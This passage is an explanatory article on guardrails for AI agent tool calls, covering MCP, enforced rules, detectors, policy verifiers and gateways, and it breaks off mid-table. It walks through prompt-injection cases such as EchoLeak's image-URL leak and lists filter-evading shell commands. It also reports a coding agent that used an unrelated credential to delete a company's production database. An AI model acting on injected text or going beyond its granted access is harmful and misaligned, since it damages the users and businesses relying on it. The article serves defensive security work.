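# Guardrails for AI agent tool calls: control planes, memory and evaluation

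## How an agent calls a tool, and how a call goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. Each action is a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, which an ordinary program executes. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, search records and move money. An agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's bad answer, which the reader can ignore.

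A guardrail is any check outside the model's reasoning that can stop, change or flag an agent's action. It can be as small as a line of code that refuses refunds above a fixed sum, or as large as a network service that all of a company's agents must go through. Following a single call from start to finish makes it clearer where such a check can sit and what it has to catch.

### One turn of the loop

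For example, a support agent at an online shop might have four tools: `read_ticket` fetches a customer's message, `look_up_order` fetches an order from the shop's records, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` sends a message to an email address. The orchestrator, which developers also call the harness, is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

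A customer opens a ticket asking for a refund because the kettle in order 1042 arrived broken. The orchestrator assembles the context, which is everything the model will read before its next step, including the shop's standing instructions, the task and the definitions of the four tools. Each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The model never sees the tool's code, so it has only the definition to work from.

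The model's first output is a request for `read_ticket`. The orchestrator runs it, adds the customer's message to the context and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so the orchestrator sends the whole context each time, now one message longer. The second pass yields a request for `look_up_order`, and the result shows a kettle at $40 that the courier delivered nine days ago. On the third pass the model asks for the refund. In the format of the Model Context Protocol, and leaving out some metadata that every request also carries, the call looks like this:

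```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "1042",
      "amount": 40.00
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool's name and the arguments, and the orchestrator added the rest of the request. No money has moved yet, because the request is only text and the model cannot make payments itself. The payment system acts only when the orchestrator forwards the request with the shop's credentials. The confirmation then goes into the context like any other result, and the model moves on to `send_email`.

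So ordinary code has control between the request and the payment, and most guardrails on tool calls run there. Such a guardrail can take little code. In *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, the developer Patrick Lambert (2026) describes a personal assistant whose orchestrator runs read-only tools at once and holds every other call until he confirms it on his phone. The orchestrator treats a tool as one that writes unless its definition explicitly marks it as read-only, so it also holds calls to any new tool he forgets to label.

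### What MCP standardises

The shop's order records, payment service and mail system may come from three suppliers, and a few years ago a developer would have written a separate connector for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces those connectors with one open standard. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it, and a fund under the Linux Foundation now oversees it. In MCP, the host is the application that contains the agent, a server is a service that offers tools, and a client is the connector inside the host that communicates with a server.

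The Model Context Protocol standardises two main exchanges for tools, described for the July 2026 revision in its *Tools* (2026). To discover tools, the client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns its tool definitions. To call a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with a name and arguments, and the server returns the result as text or structured data, with a flag for errors.

An unknown tool or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. If a tool runs but can't do the job, for example because the date is in the past or the amount breaks a business rule, it returns an ordinary result with the error flag set. Clients should pass this result to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and retry. This design is sensible because most such errors are in effect typing mistakes, but it also means that a refusal doesn't end the loop. The model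 receives the refusal as context and may respond with a better call or an attempt to get around the obstacle.

MCP does not decide whether a call is permitted, so using it is not in itself a guardrail. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. But the overview of the Model Context Protocol states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), contains the same sentence. A refund of $40 and a refund of $40,000 are equally valid messages. A server may limit the tools it lists to those the caller's permissions cover, but somebody still has to write the permissions. Other protocols have the same limitation. HTTP, for example, doesn't decide who may read a bank statement.

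Lambert's orchestrator relies on a read-only label, which is an MCP annotation, a description of a tool's behaviour written by the server's operator. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Lambert can trust his labels because he wrote the server himself. Anyone who connected a stranger's server to the same orchestrator would let the stranger choose which of that server's tools skip the confirmation.

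### Two routes to a bad call, and the authority that lets it through

Suppose the agent had requested a $400 refund on that $40 kettle. This could have happened in at least two ways. An attacker might have put a line in the ticket for the agent to read, saying that the shop now pays tenfold compensation for breakages. Or the model might have got the figure wrong without any attack.

The payment may have gone through because the shop gave its agent too much authority, such as a credential that works for any order and any amount when the job needs only refunds up to the price paid. Excess authority doesn't cause bad calls, but it increases the harm they can do, whether they come from hostile text or a mistake.

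The JSON is the same in every case and doesn't record where the figure came from. A check that compares the amount with the order's price would catch both the attack and the slip without distinguishing between them. But it would pass a $40 refund on an order whose buyer never complained. To catch that refund, a guardrail needs information about what led up to the call.

### Hostile text: prompt injection and EchoLeak

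Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that a language model processes. The orchestrator may store the shop's instructions, the tool definitions and the customer's ticket separately, but it has to join them before the model can read them, and the model computes its next token from the whole sequence. Special markers show where the ticket begins and ends, and training teaches models to give the shop's instructions more weight than text between such markers. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the ticket, but the markers are also tokens, and no mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will treat the text between them only as information.

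Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent. They write the query with a placeholder and send the customer's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value. A language model has no equivalent placeholder. Reddy and Gujral (2025) draw the same contrast in *EchoLeak*, arguing that checking input against a schema can't reliably stop prompt injection because natural language has no fixed form to check against. The schema for `issue_refund` can require the amount to be a number, but it can't detect that the number came from a stranger's sentence.

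Training or instructing the model to ignore every command inside a ticket doesn't work for a support agent, because "please refund my order" is a command inside a ticket, and acting on it is the agent's job. The shop wants the model to treat the customer's words as a request to be decided by the shop's policy, and to ignore the customer's claims about what that policy is. People usually make this distinction without effort. A model has to judge what the text means, and an attacker can keep rewording the ticket until the model misjudges it.

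EchoLeak is the best-documented case of hostile text being used against a widely used product. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from the mail and documents that the employee can open. In Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction, the attacker sends the employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The email's text leads the model to put confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

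Microsoft's defences included a classifier trained to spot injection attempts, but the email got past it by reading like an ordinary business request to a human colleague. A filter on links and a list of approved web domains also failed. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, as 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

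Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known instance of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a production system. That is a bit strong, since it was a working demonstration against a live product and, by their own timeline, there was no evidence that anyone other than the researchers ever used it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term prompt injection, describes it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He traces them all to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The shop's agent has all three, in `look_up_order`, `read_ticket` and `send_email`. The trifecta describes only data theft, however, and a fraudulent refund requires just a ticket and `issue_refund`, with no access to private records.

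Copilot couldn't send email by itself. The data leaked when its answer was displayed, because loading an image sends its address to the server hosting it, and that address can contain data. If the shop's chat window loads images in the same way, even perfect checks on all four tools would miss a leak like this.

### A mistake with too much authority: the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reports that it deleted the data with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

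*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It searched for another, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held live customer data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place. The whole thing took nine seconds. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

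Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later restored everything. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane's post and many retellings predate it, so the story often ends with three months of lost data.

Crane puts a lot of weight on what he calls the agent's confession. When asked to explain the deletion, the model wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model answers such a question by writing a plausible explanation from its context, which by then included the deletion and the owner's anger. The explanation fits the sequence of events, but it isn't a log of what caused them.

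The token's role is better established than the rest of the story, though the two sides disagree about it. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway never warned him that it could do anything else, and that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or a single project, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens are limited in where they work, and one restricted to the staging environment should have protected the database. But Crane is also complaining about what a token can do, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that can manage domains but can't delete volumes. (Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that act for a user.) On either account, the agent could read a file containing a credential that could wipe out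 the business.

The form of the call also matters. PocketOS's agent made the deletion through a general command that sends a request to a web address, rather than a dedicated tool such as `delete_database`. The instruction to delete was in the command's argument, so a guardrail that checked only tool names could not have distinguished this call from the agent's routine commands. Railway already kept volumes that customers deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent's request went to the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay there.

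Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server for agents, arguing that an agent can't go rogue because the server's tools form a fixed set. The server's short-lived tokens are an improvement, since they cover only the projects the user picks. But an agent with a fixed set of tools can still misuse one of them, for example by calling `issue_refund` to pay the wrong person.

### A common vocabulary: the OWASP list

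Security teams can take names for most of these failures from the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which OWASP, a non-profit best known for its rankings of flaws in web applications, published in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario present the list as a shared language for the field and attach a known incident to most of the entries. The examples below are invented for the shop.

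| OWASP entry | What it might look like at the shop |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text in a ticket turns the agent from answering a customer to copying out order records |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses `issue_refund`, a legitimate tool, to empty an account |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent comes across a finance manager's password and pays with it |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A supplier's MCP server offers a tampered `look_up_order` |
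| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Words from a ticket end up running as a program on the shop's machines |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false rule that an attacker planted in the agent's stored memory misdirects later sessions |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A forged message from the warehouse's agent confirms a return that never arrived |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong stock figure sets off hundreds of automatic refunds |
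| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished summary persuades a manager to approve a fraudulent refund |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it, and conceals this |

EchoLeak is the list's own example for ASI01. The PocketOS deletion, which came later, is harder to classify. The stray token belongs under ASI03 and the destructive command under ASI02, and a reader who took the confession at face value might argue for ASI10. The deletion began with an agent treating live data as test data, and that mistake has no entry of its own. Security specialists wrote the list, and most of it concerns attackers or agents that behave like them. A shop using it as a checklist could cover all ten entries and still have no rule that checks a refund against the price of the kettle.

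## Instructions, detectors and enforced rules

The shop has three ways to stop its agent from refunding $400 for a $40 kettle. It can write in the agent's standing instructions that a refund must never exceed the price paid. It can have a second model read each proposed refund and estimate whether something is wrong. Or it can put a few lines of code in front of the payment service to look up the order and refuse any refund larger than the price paid. Developers and vendors call all three guardrails, but they fail in different ways and different people can override them.

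An instruction is text in the context. It takes almost no effort to add and can express any rule the shop can put into words. It's useful even when a stricter check backs it up, because an agent with the limit in its context can explain it to the customer instead of attempting a call that will be blocked. But everything else in the context also influences the model, so anyone who can add text there can try to override the instruction. A customer can do this through the ticket, and the operator of a tool server can hide commands in a tool's description, an attack that Microsoft lists among the main risks of MCP. The model can also ignore an instruction when there is no attacker, and the resulting call produces no error and looks like any other. An instruction is therefore not a guardrail if the term means a check outside the model's reasoning.

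A detector is a model that scores a text or a call. Some detectors are classifiers, small models trained to sort text into fixed categories such as "injection" and "harmless". Others are general language models prompted to review the agent's work. A detector runs separately from the agent, so the agent can't ignore it, but an attacker can look for wording that scores low. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier this way. A reviewing model that reads the ticket is also open to injection from it. Whoever runs the detector sets its threshold, the score above which the orchestrator blocks a call. Any threshold lets some attacks through and blocks some legitimate calls.

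An enforced rule is ordinary code whose answer the orchestrator or the tool obeys:

```python
def may_refund(order, amount):
    return 0 < amount <= order.price_paid
```

The wording of the ticket can't change this comparison. To override it, someone has to edit the code or the order record, or find a way to issue a refund without going through the check. A rule like this fails every time in the cases its author didn't think of. For example, this one would let the agent refund the same kettle twice.

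Whether a judgement is binding doesn't depend on who or what made it. A detector's score is binding if the orchestrator blocks every call that scores above the threshold, and a rule in code is merely advisory if it only logs a warning.

### How often instructions fail

Microsoft tested safety instructions in the prompt as the only protection and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Its testers wrote 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, covering the risks on the OWASP list. Microsoft reported the result in an April 2026 post introducing its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks tool calls against fixed rules.

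The post doesn't give the count behind that percentage, but 12 violations in the 45 adversarial prompts and 16 in all 60 prompts both match it exactly. Microsoft also says that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 of 45. If the count was 16 and every violation came from an adversarial prompt, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time. The sample is small either way. For 12 of 45, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 41%.

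The post doesn't identify the model or the instructions, so the figure can't serve as a failure rate for instructions in general. It came from an internal test by a company presenting its alternative. Siddique's *Agent Control Plane*, an earlier project by a member of the toolkit's team, gives the same 26.67% for prompt-based safety, against 0% with enforced rules. Because the figures match to two decimal places, this looks more like one experiment reported twice than a replication. The 0% is also limited evidence, since people who write both the attacks and the rules can make sure the rules cover the attacks. Still, a failure rate well above zero is enough to support Microsoft's conclusion that instruction-following shouldn't count as a security boundary.

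### What a detector's error rates mean on a busy day

Suppose the shop buys a detector with 99% recall, meaning that it flags 99% of attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of legitimate calls. The agent makes 10,000 calls, one of which is an attack. The detector will almost certainly catch it. It will also flag 1% of the other 9,999 calls, which is about 100 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm is real is

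(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1%.

If the shop blocks every call that raises an alarm, it turns away about 100 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. An employee who reviews the alarms instead has to clear about 100 harmless calls for each real attack, and will probably have stopped reading closely by the time one comes. Catching a larger share of attacks hardly improves this ratio, because the false alarms come from legitimate calls. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 legitimate calls.

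The shop can also run the detector where attacks are more common. If one in 100 calls for, say, large refunds on new accounts is an attack, the same detector raises about one false alarm for each attack it catches. Whether a detector is good enough therefore depends on which calls it checks, and a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't account for this.

### The argument for limits outside the model

The argument for enforced rules is that a model can be misled by an attacker or by its own error. Because the model acts on the world only through the orchestrator, the limits on its actions belong there, in code that stays the same even when the model is misled.

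Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reach this conclusion in guidance covered in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They write that "the model is never the control" and recommend default-deny for tool calls, meaning that code refuses any call that no rule expressly permits. AWS sells software that does this, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but readers can check the argument without trusting AWS.

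Injected instructions can mislead today's models. Measured resistance depends heavily on how the attack is worded, which complicates the usual argument that newer models resist injection better and that the problem will shrink until it no longer matters. *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*, an informal test by one person, planted an instruction to send a credential to an attacker. When the instruction was conspicuous, 37% of the models complied. When it read like a natural part of the material, 73% did, with the same task, tool and credential. The test counts models rather than attempts, so it gives no failure rate for any single model, but it is a good reason to distrust resistance scores based on clumsy attacks.

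Low failure rates also add up, because tickets are free to send and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets through at least once about 63% of the time. If the model is ten times as resistant, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% after 1,000 attempts.

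The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones aren't. If a model that ignores a sentence once would ignore it every time, repeating the sentence gains nothing and 63% is too high. An attacker who rewords the ticket after each refusal may do better than 63%, so a fair test of a defence has to let the attacker adapt. Better models make successful attacks rarer, which may be enough where the worst outcome is a mistaken refund for a kettle, but not where a tool can delete a company's database.

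The system is built so that the model can make tool calls only through the orchestrator, and enforcement would be hopeless otherwise. But the model's answers can also cause harm. In EchoLeak, data leaked through an image in the answer, and a reply promising the customer $400 can do harm before any tool runs. An agent with a general command tool, like the one at PocketOS, can make every call through the orchestrator and still reach whatever its credentials allow. If it can edit the orchestrator's configuration, it can also change its own limits.

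The premise therefore holds only if the shop has found every exit. Narrow access makes an overlooked exit less dangerous, because the agent can't leak a file it can't read. Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security company Concentric AI, makes this point in Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails*, adding that injection detection lowers the rate of bad outcomes but never to zero.

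The argument for putting the limits in code at the boundary is weakest here, because it assumes that such code can recognise a bad call. A price check passes a $40 refund whether the customer complained about a broken kettle or only asked how to descale it.

Fixed rules can also interfere with legitimate work. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, found this when they tested several guards on an airline's customer-service agent. One guard, ToolGuard, turns a written policy into code that checks each call. In single runs, it raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 87% to 97%, but cut the share of permitted changes completed correctly from 43% to 21%. The code may have blocked valid changes, or the agent may have given up after a refusal it could have resolved. With PolicyGuard, which has a language model read the conversation before each change,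 the agent handled every forbidden request correctly and completed 44% of permitted changes correctly.

People can also write the wrong rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be $500 or less, then gives a rule that permits amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Software can find some mistakes in rules. A post on AWS's security blog describes an analysis that translates each rule into a mathematical formula and detects rules that permit everything, forbid everything or contain impossible conditions. It wouldn't catch the refund mistake, because "below 500" is a sensible condition and only someone who knows what the company meant can see that it's wrong. It also wouldn't flag a $500 cap for allowing a $400 refund on the kettle.

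This objection also applies to instructions, since a person writes those too. A mistake in code at least produces the same wrong answer each time, so someone can reproduce it, correct it and add a test. The check is also fast. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* reports a total of 0.069 milliseconds per checked action, excluding network delay, with most of that time spent on the audit log.

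Limits that code can express belong in code outside the agent's model. When a limit depends on meaning, another model currently has to read the conversation, so the argument doesn't support the broader claim that "the model is never the control". That other model can still run outside the agent, with its own instructions and a narrower job.

### PolicyGuide: a verifier that follows the procedure

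PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, checks whether the agent has followed the company's procedure so far. Before deployment, a language model converts the written policy into a graph, in effect a flow chart. Its nodes are steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, obtaining consent and authorising a particular write call (one that changes records).

The verifier, another language model, runs after each customer message and before the agent responds. Ordinary code saves each request's position in the graph. The verifier starts there, moves past every step that the conversation satisfies and stops at the first one that it doesn't. The orchestrator then sends the agent a message naming the missing step. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, but the customer's messages are enough to establish choices and consent. At the shop, a ticket claiming that the company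 now pays tenfold compensation wouldn't advance the refund, because no tool result would confirm the claim.

If the agent attempts a write call that the graph hasn't yet authorised, code removes the call before it runs and the verifier sends corrective advice. This happens only once per customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will get it through. PolicyGuide also fails open, so the agent carries on unchecked if the verifier breaks.

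Kang and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and software checks the final state of the database. They ran each task four times and measured the share that the agent completed correctly all four times. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the results were:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 62% |
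| Retail | 60% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 61% |
| Mean | 42% | 62% |

The gain in retail isn't statistically significant. Telecom, where most of the improvement occurred, has long procedures in which the agent must diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the result. A guard that checks only write calls can't help much there, because the agent may have made its mistake several messages earlier. PolicyGuard reached only 20%.

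In one comparison, they removed the verifier and gave the agent the finished graph as an instruction in its own prompt. The agent completed permitted changes no more reliably than it had without the graph, and its overall score on a set of 40 retail tasks fell from 58% to 35%. So the verifier's benefit didn't come simply from having the procedure written out clearly.

PolicyGuide also helped against simulated customers who lied about their eligibility. On 20 attack tasks with four attempts each, 9% of attempts succeeded with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% with no guard. The two guards allowed roughly seven and ten successes, which is too close to rank them. The attacks came from persuasive customers rather than instructions hidden in retrieved documents, so the test provides little evidence about attacks like EchoLeak.

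Kang and colleagues themselves advise against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation.

### The decision gate: code for facts, a model for questions

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a cheaper design that splits the checking between code and a model. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy for each write tool into code that computes facts from tool results, yes/no questions about the conversation, and a logical rule that combines the answers. At the shop, the code would compare the refund with the order's price, and one question might be whether the customer had asked for a refund.

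A decision model answers the questions by returning only a probability for each fixed answer, rather than generating text like an ordinary language model. The gate counts an answer as "no" only when the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so doubtful calls go through. If the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule, the orchestrator discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong. After two flagged attempts, the next proposal runs without a check. On telecom tasks, a second check looks for unfinished troubleshooting steps before the agent transfers the customer or gives up.

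All eight agent models tested on telecom tasks improved with the gate. The share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 40% to 81%. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 75% without the gate and 83% with it, so it needed the gate less but still benefited, at least when customers weren't attacking it. On airline tasks, four models improved and two got worse.

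The source of the gains is less clear. In a single airline run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was 50% with no gate, 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. On those figures, most of the gain came from the ordinary code. Flagging every write call once, without checking anything, didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did. That model may have benefited from the second try rather than the gate's verdict.

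A more serious problem is that the telecom gain disappeared when a different language model played the customer. The score changed by −1.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4. An improvement that depends on which model simulates the customer may not carry over to real customers.

The gate also misses mistakes that don't break the policy. Of 101 incorrect write calls in the development data, 42 violated none of the compiled questions, because the questions encoded the company's policy and not the customer's request. For example, a shop agent might refund the whole $40 when the customer wanted only a replacement lid.

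The decision model's estimated cost was under $0.002 per airline task, about a tenth of what GPT-4.1 would cost as the judge, and success rates were similar. That makes frequent checks affordable. But neither JevAct nor PolicyGuide, as tested, can block a call if the agent keeps attempting it.

### A detector's score inside a fixed rule

AWS has combined the two approaches by having a model make the judgement and a rule enforce it. On 16 June 2026 it released a programming interface that returns numerical scores for a piece of text and leaves the customer to decide what to do with them (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). A day later it let customers use those scores in the rules of its gateway, a network service that an agent's calls pass through (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). For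 example, a rule can now forbid a call if the injection score for one of its arguments exceeds 0.4. The agent can't ignore the rule as it could ignore advice, but it can retry the call with different wording.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement", which is accurate for comparing a text's score with a threshold but not for the score itself. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) set a rule to block text that scored above 0.2 for violence, the default threshold, and sent the same threatening Japanese sentence four times. The gateway blocked it three times. Jinno thinks the score was probably fluctuating around the threshold.

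According to *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, the API's scores for sensitive information measure the model's confidence, while its other type of score measures the severity of the content. A severity score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance that the text is harmful.

Jinno reports that AWS recommends choosing thresholds from data. The gateway has a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything, and the operator can use the recorded scores to count misses and false alarms at different thresholds. Ordinary traffic is enough to estimate false alarms, but when one call in 10,000 is an attack, it contains too few attacks to estimate misses well, so the shop would also need a set of attacks to send through.

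When the gateway can't evaluate a detector rule, it blocks the call. Jinno discovered this after writing a single rule to cover two services. The gateway accepted the rule, then rejected every request to one of the services, including harmless ones. Separate rules with the same content worked for both. PolicyGuide does the opposite. Blocking is safer for payments, but a configuration error can then shut down the shop's support.

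An AWS policy can also combine a detector's score with ordinary conditions on the call's arguments. The shop could forbid all refunds above the order's price and use the injection score only on calls that pass that test. An attacker who got past the detector could then get $40 for the kettle but not $400. A low score should never lift the price limit, because an attacker could then get past both checks by finding wording that the detector rates as harmless.

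## The control plane: where tool calls are intercepted and decided

A rule that caps refunds at the order's price protects the shop only if every refund is checked against it. That depends on where in the system the rule runs and what else the agent can access.

### Deciding a call and blocking it

Network engineers separate the control plane, where routers choose routes for traffic, from the data plane, which carries the traffic. For an agent's tool calls, the data plane is the path from the orchestrator to the tool and back. In the control plane, people write rules about those calls, and software distributes and applies the rules. The shop changes the control plane when it lowers its refund limit, while the $40 refund for the kettle moves on the data plane. MCP provides only a data plane, so the shop has to add the control plane itself.

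A decision point is the component that evaluates a rule, and an enforcement point is the component that blocks or passes the call based on the result. In a small system, they can be adjacent lines of code. A company with fifty agents may prefer a single decision point, so its security staff can change a rule in one place. It still needs an enforcement point for each agent, and each one has to query the decision point before every call, wait for the result and apply it.

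In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force had also required that the controlled programs be unable to tamper with the check. For an agent, this means that every tool call must go through the check and that the agent must not be able to alter it. The second condition is harder to meet for coding agents, because they edit files as part of their ordinary work and the check's configuration is often a file.

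### Hook, gateway and sandbox

A hook is a fixed place in the agent's loop where the orchestrator pauses for a decision. Code at a hook can use everything the orchestrator holds, including the ticket, earlier tool results and the customer's identity. The code can also check calls to tools that run on the agent's own machine. But it receives the request before execution and can't control what follows. Once the orchestrator starts a script, nothing the script does triggers another hook.

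Hooks also differ between products. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) connects three agent products to one outside decision point. Claude Code and Cursor, both coding agents, run a separate command at each hook, while Nvidia's toolkit needs Python code inside the agent's own process. The setup for Claude Code goes in a settings file in the user's home directory, so an agent that can write to that file may be able to remove its own guardrail.

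A gateway checks calls on their way to remote tools. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's credentials, whatever framework the developers used, so one gateway can cover agents from several teams. It receives the conversation only if the orchestrator forwards it, and calls to local tools don't pass through it. It also works only if the agent has no other route to the remote tools. If the payment service accepts requests from anyone with the right password, and the agent can find that password, the agent can call the service directly. The shop can prevent this by giving the password only to the gateway.

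A sandbox limits a process from the outside, through the operating system or a virtual machine. If it restricts network access, the agent's process and every program it starts, including those nobody thought of as tools, can connect only to listed addresses. Because this restriction works by destination, it can't allow a $40 refund and block a $400 one that goes to the same address.

The differences show up when the same actions meet each placement:

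| Action | Hook in the orchestrator | Gateway | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` for $400 on the $40 kettle | Can block it | Can block it if it can look up the order | Passes it, since the address is on the list |
| `issue_refund` for $40 when the buyer never complained | Can block it, using the conversation | Passes it unless the orchestrator forwards the conversation | Passes it |
| A script that contacts the payment service directly | Receives only the command that starts the script | Never receives it | Blocks it if the service's address isn't on the list |
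| An answer with order data hidden in an image's address | Can block it with a hook on answers | Never receives it | Passes it, because the reader's browser loads the image |

No single mechanism covers all four rows, so it makes sense to combine them. The sandbox can limit connections to the model provider and the gateway, the gateway can hold the credentials and check each call, and a hook can handle checks that depend on the conversation.

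### An agent with a shell

Suppose a developer gives the support agent a fifth tool, `run_command`, so that it can sort a customer's spreadsheet. An attacker then submits a ticket that gets the model to write and run a short script that sends a payment request. The agent never calls `issue_refund`, so a gateway that checks calls to that tool doesn't check the payment request. The PocketOS deletion similarly went through a general command, using a token from an unrelated file.

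The hook receives the call to `run_command`, but the argument is a shell command, and the same operation can be written in many ways. To try out the adapters, bar-capsule supplied a small decision point that blocked destructive commands by matching patterns. A reviewer, rocklambros, found that it missed `rm -fr /`, which is `rm -rf /` with two letters swapped, and `find / -delete`, which deletes the same files with a different program. The patterns were only an illustration, and bar-capsule has since added the missing ones. Even so, a command that starts a script can look harmless whatever the script contains.

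Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a local tool that executes code. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it in a March post on tool annotations and warns that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or with the agent itself. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that data can't leave.

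Here the sandbox would stop the script from reaching the payment service. The script could still contact the gateway, but the gateway would apply the same price limit to its request as to any other.

Network isolation blocks outside connections unless someone has permitted them, while a target allowlist names the systems the agent may act on. The allowlist matters when the agent's task requires broad network access. The 2026 incident in a test of Google's Gemini shows what can happen when both are missing. With no network barrier around the test and no list for code to check targets against, only the model's own judgment of what belongs to the test keeps the agent from acting on other people's systems.

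An address list can also be too permissive. Data can leave through an allowed site that accepts uploads or comments, and a list of approved domains failed to stop EchoLeak.

### One refund through Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

The April 2026 version of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sits between an MCP client and its servers. It checks calls, scans tool definitions before the model reads them, and inspects results before they enter the context. Every agent has a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls when the agent breaks a rule and can recover later. Operators can terminate an agent immediately. This version judges each call separately, so it can't detect a harmful sequence of permitted calls.

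For its next version, the toolkit takes its rules from the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification with working software. Microsoft argues that existing rule engines can say whether a credential may use a resource, but have no concept of an agent's loop. ACS specifies when to ask the engine, what to send it and what its answers oblige the orchestrator to do. A file called a manifest says which rule applies at each of eight interception points:

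| Interception point | When the orchestrator asks |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session begins |
| `input` | When the customer's request arrives |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model reads the context |
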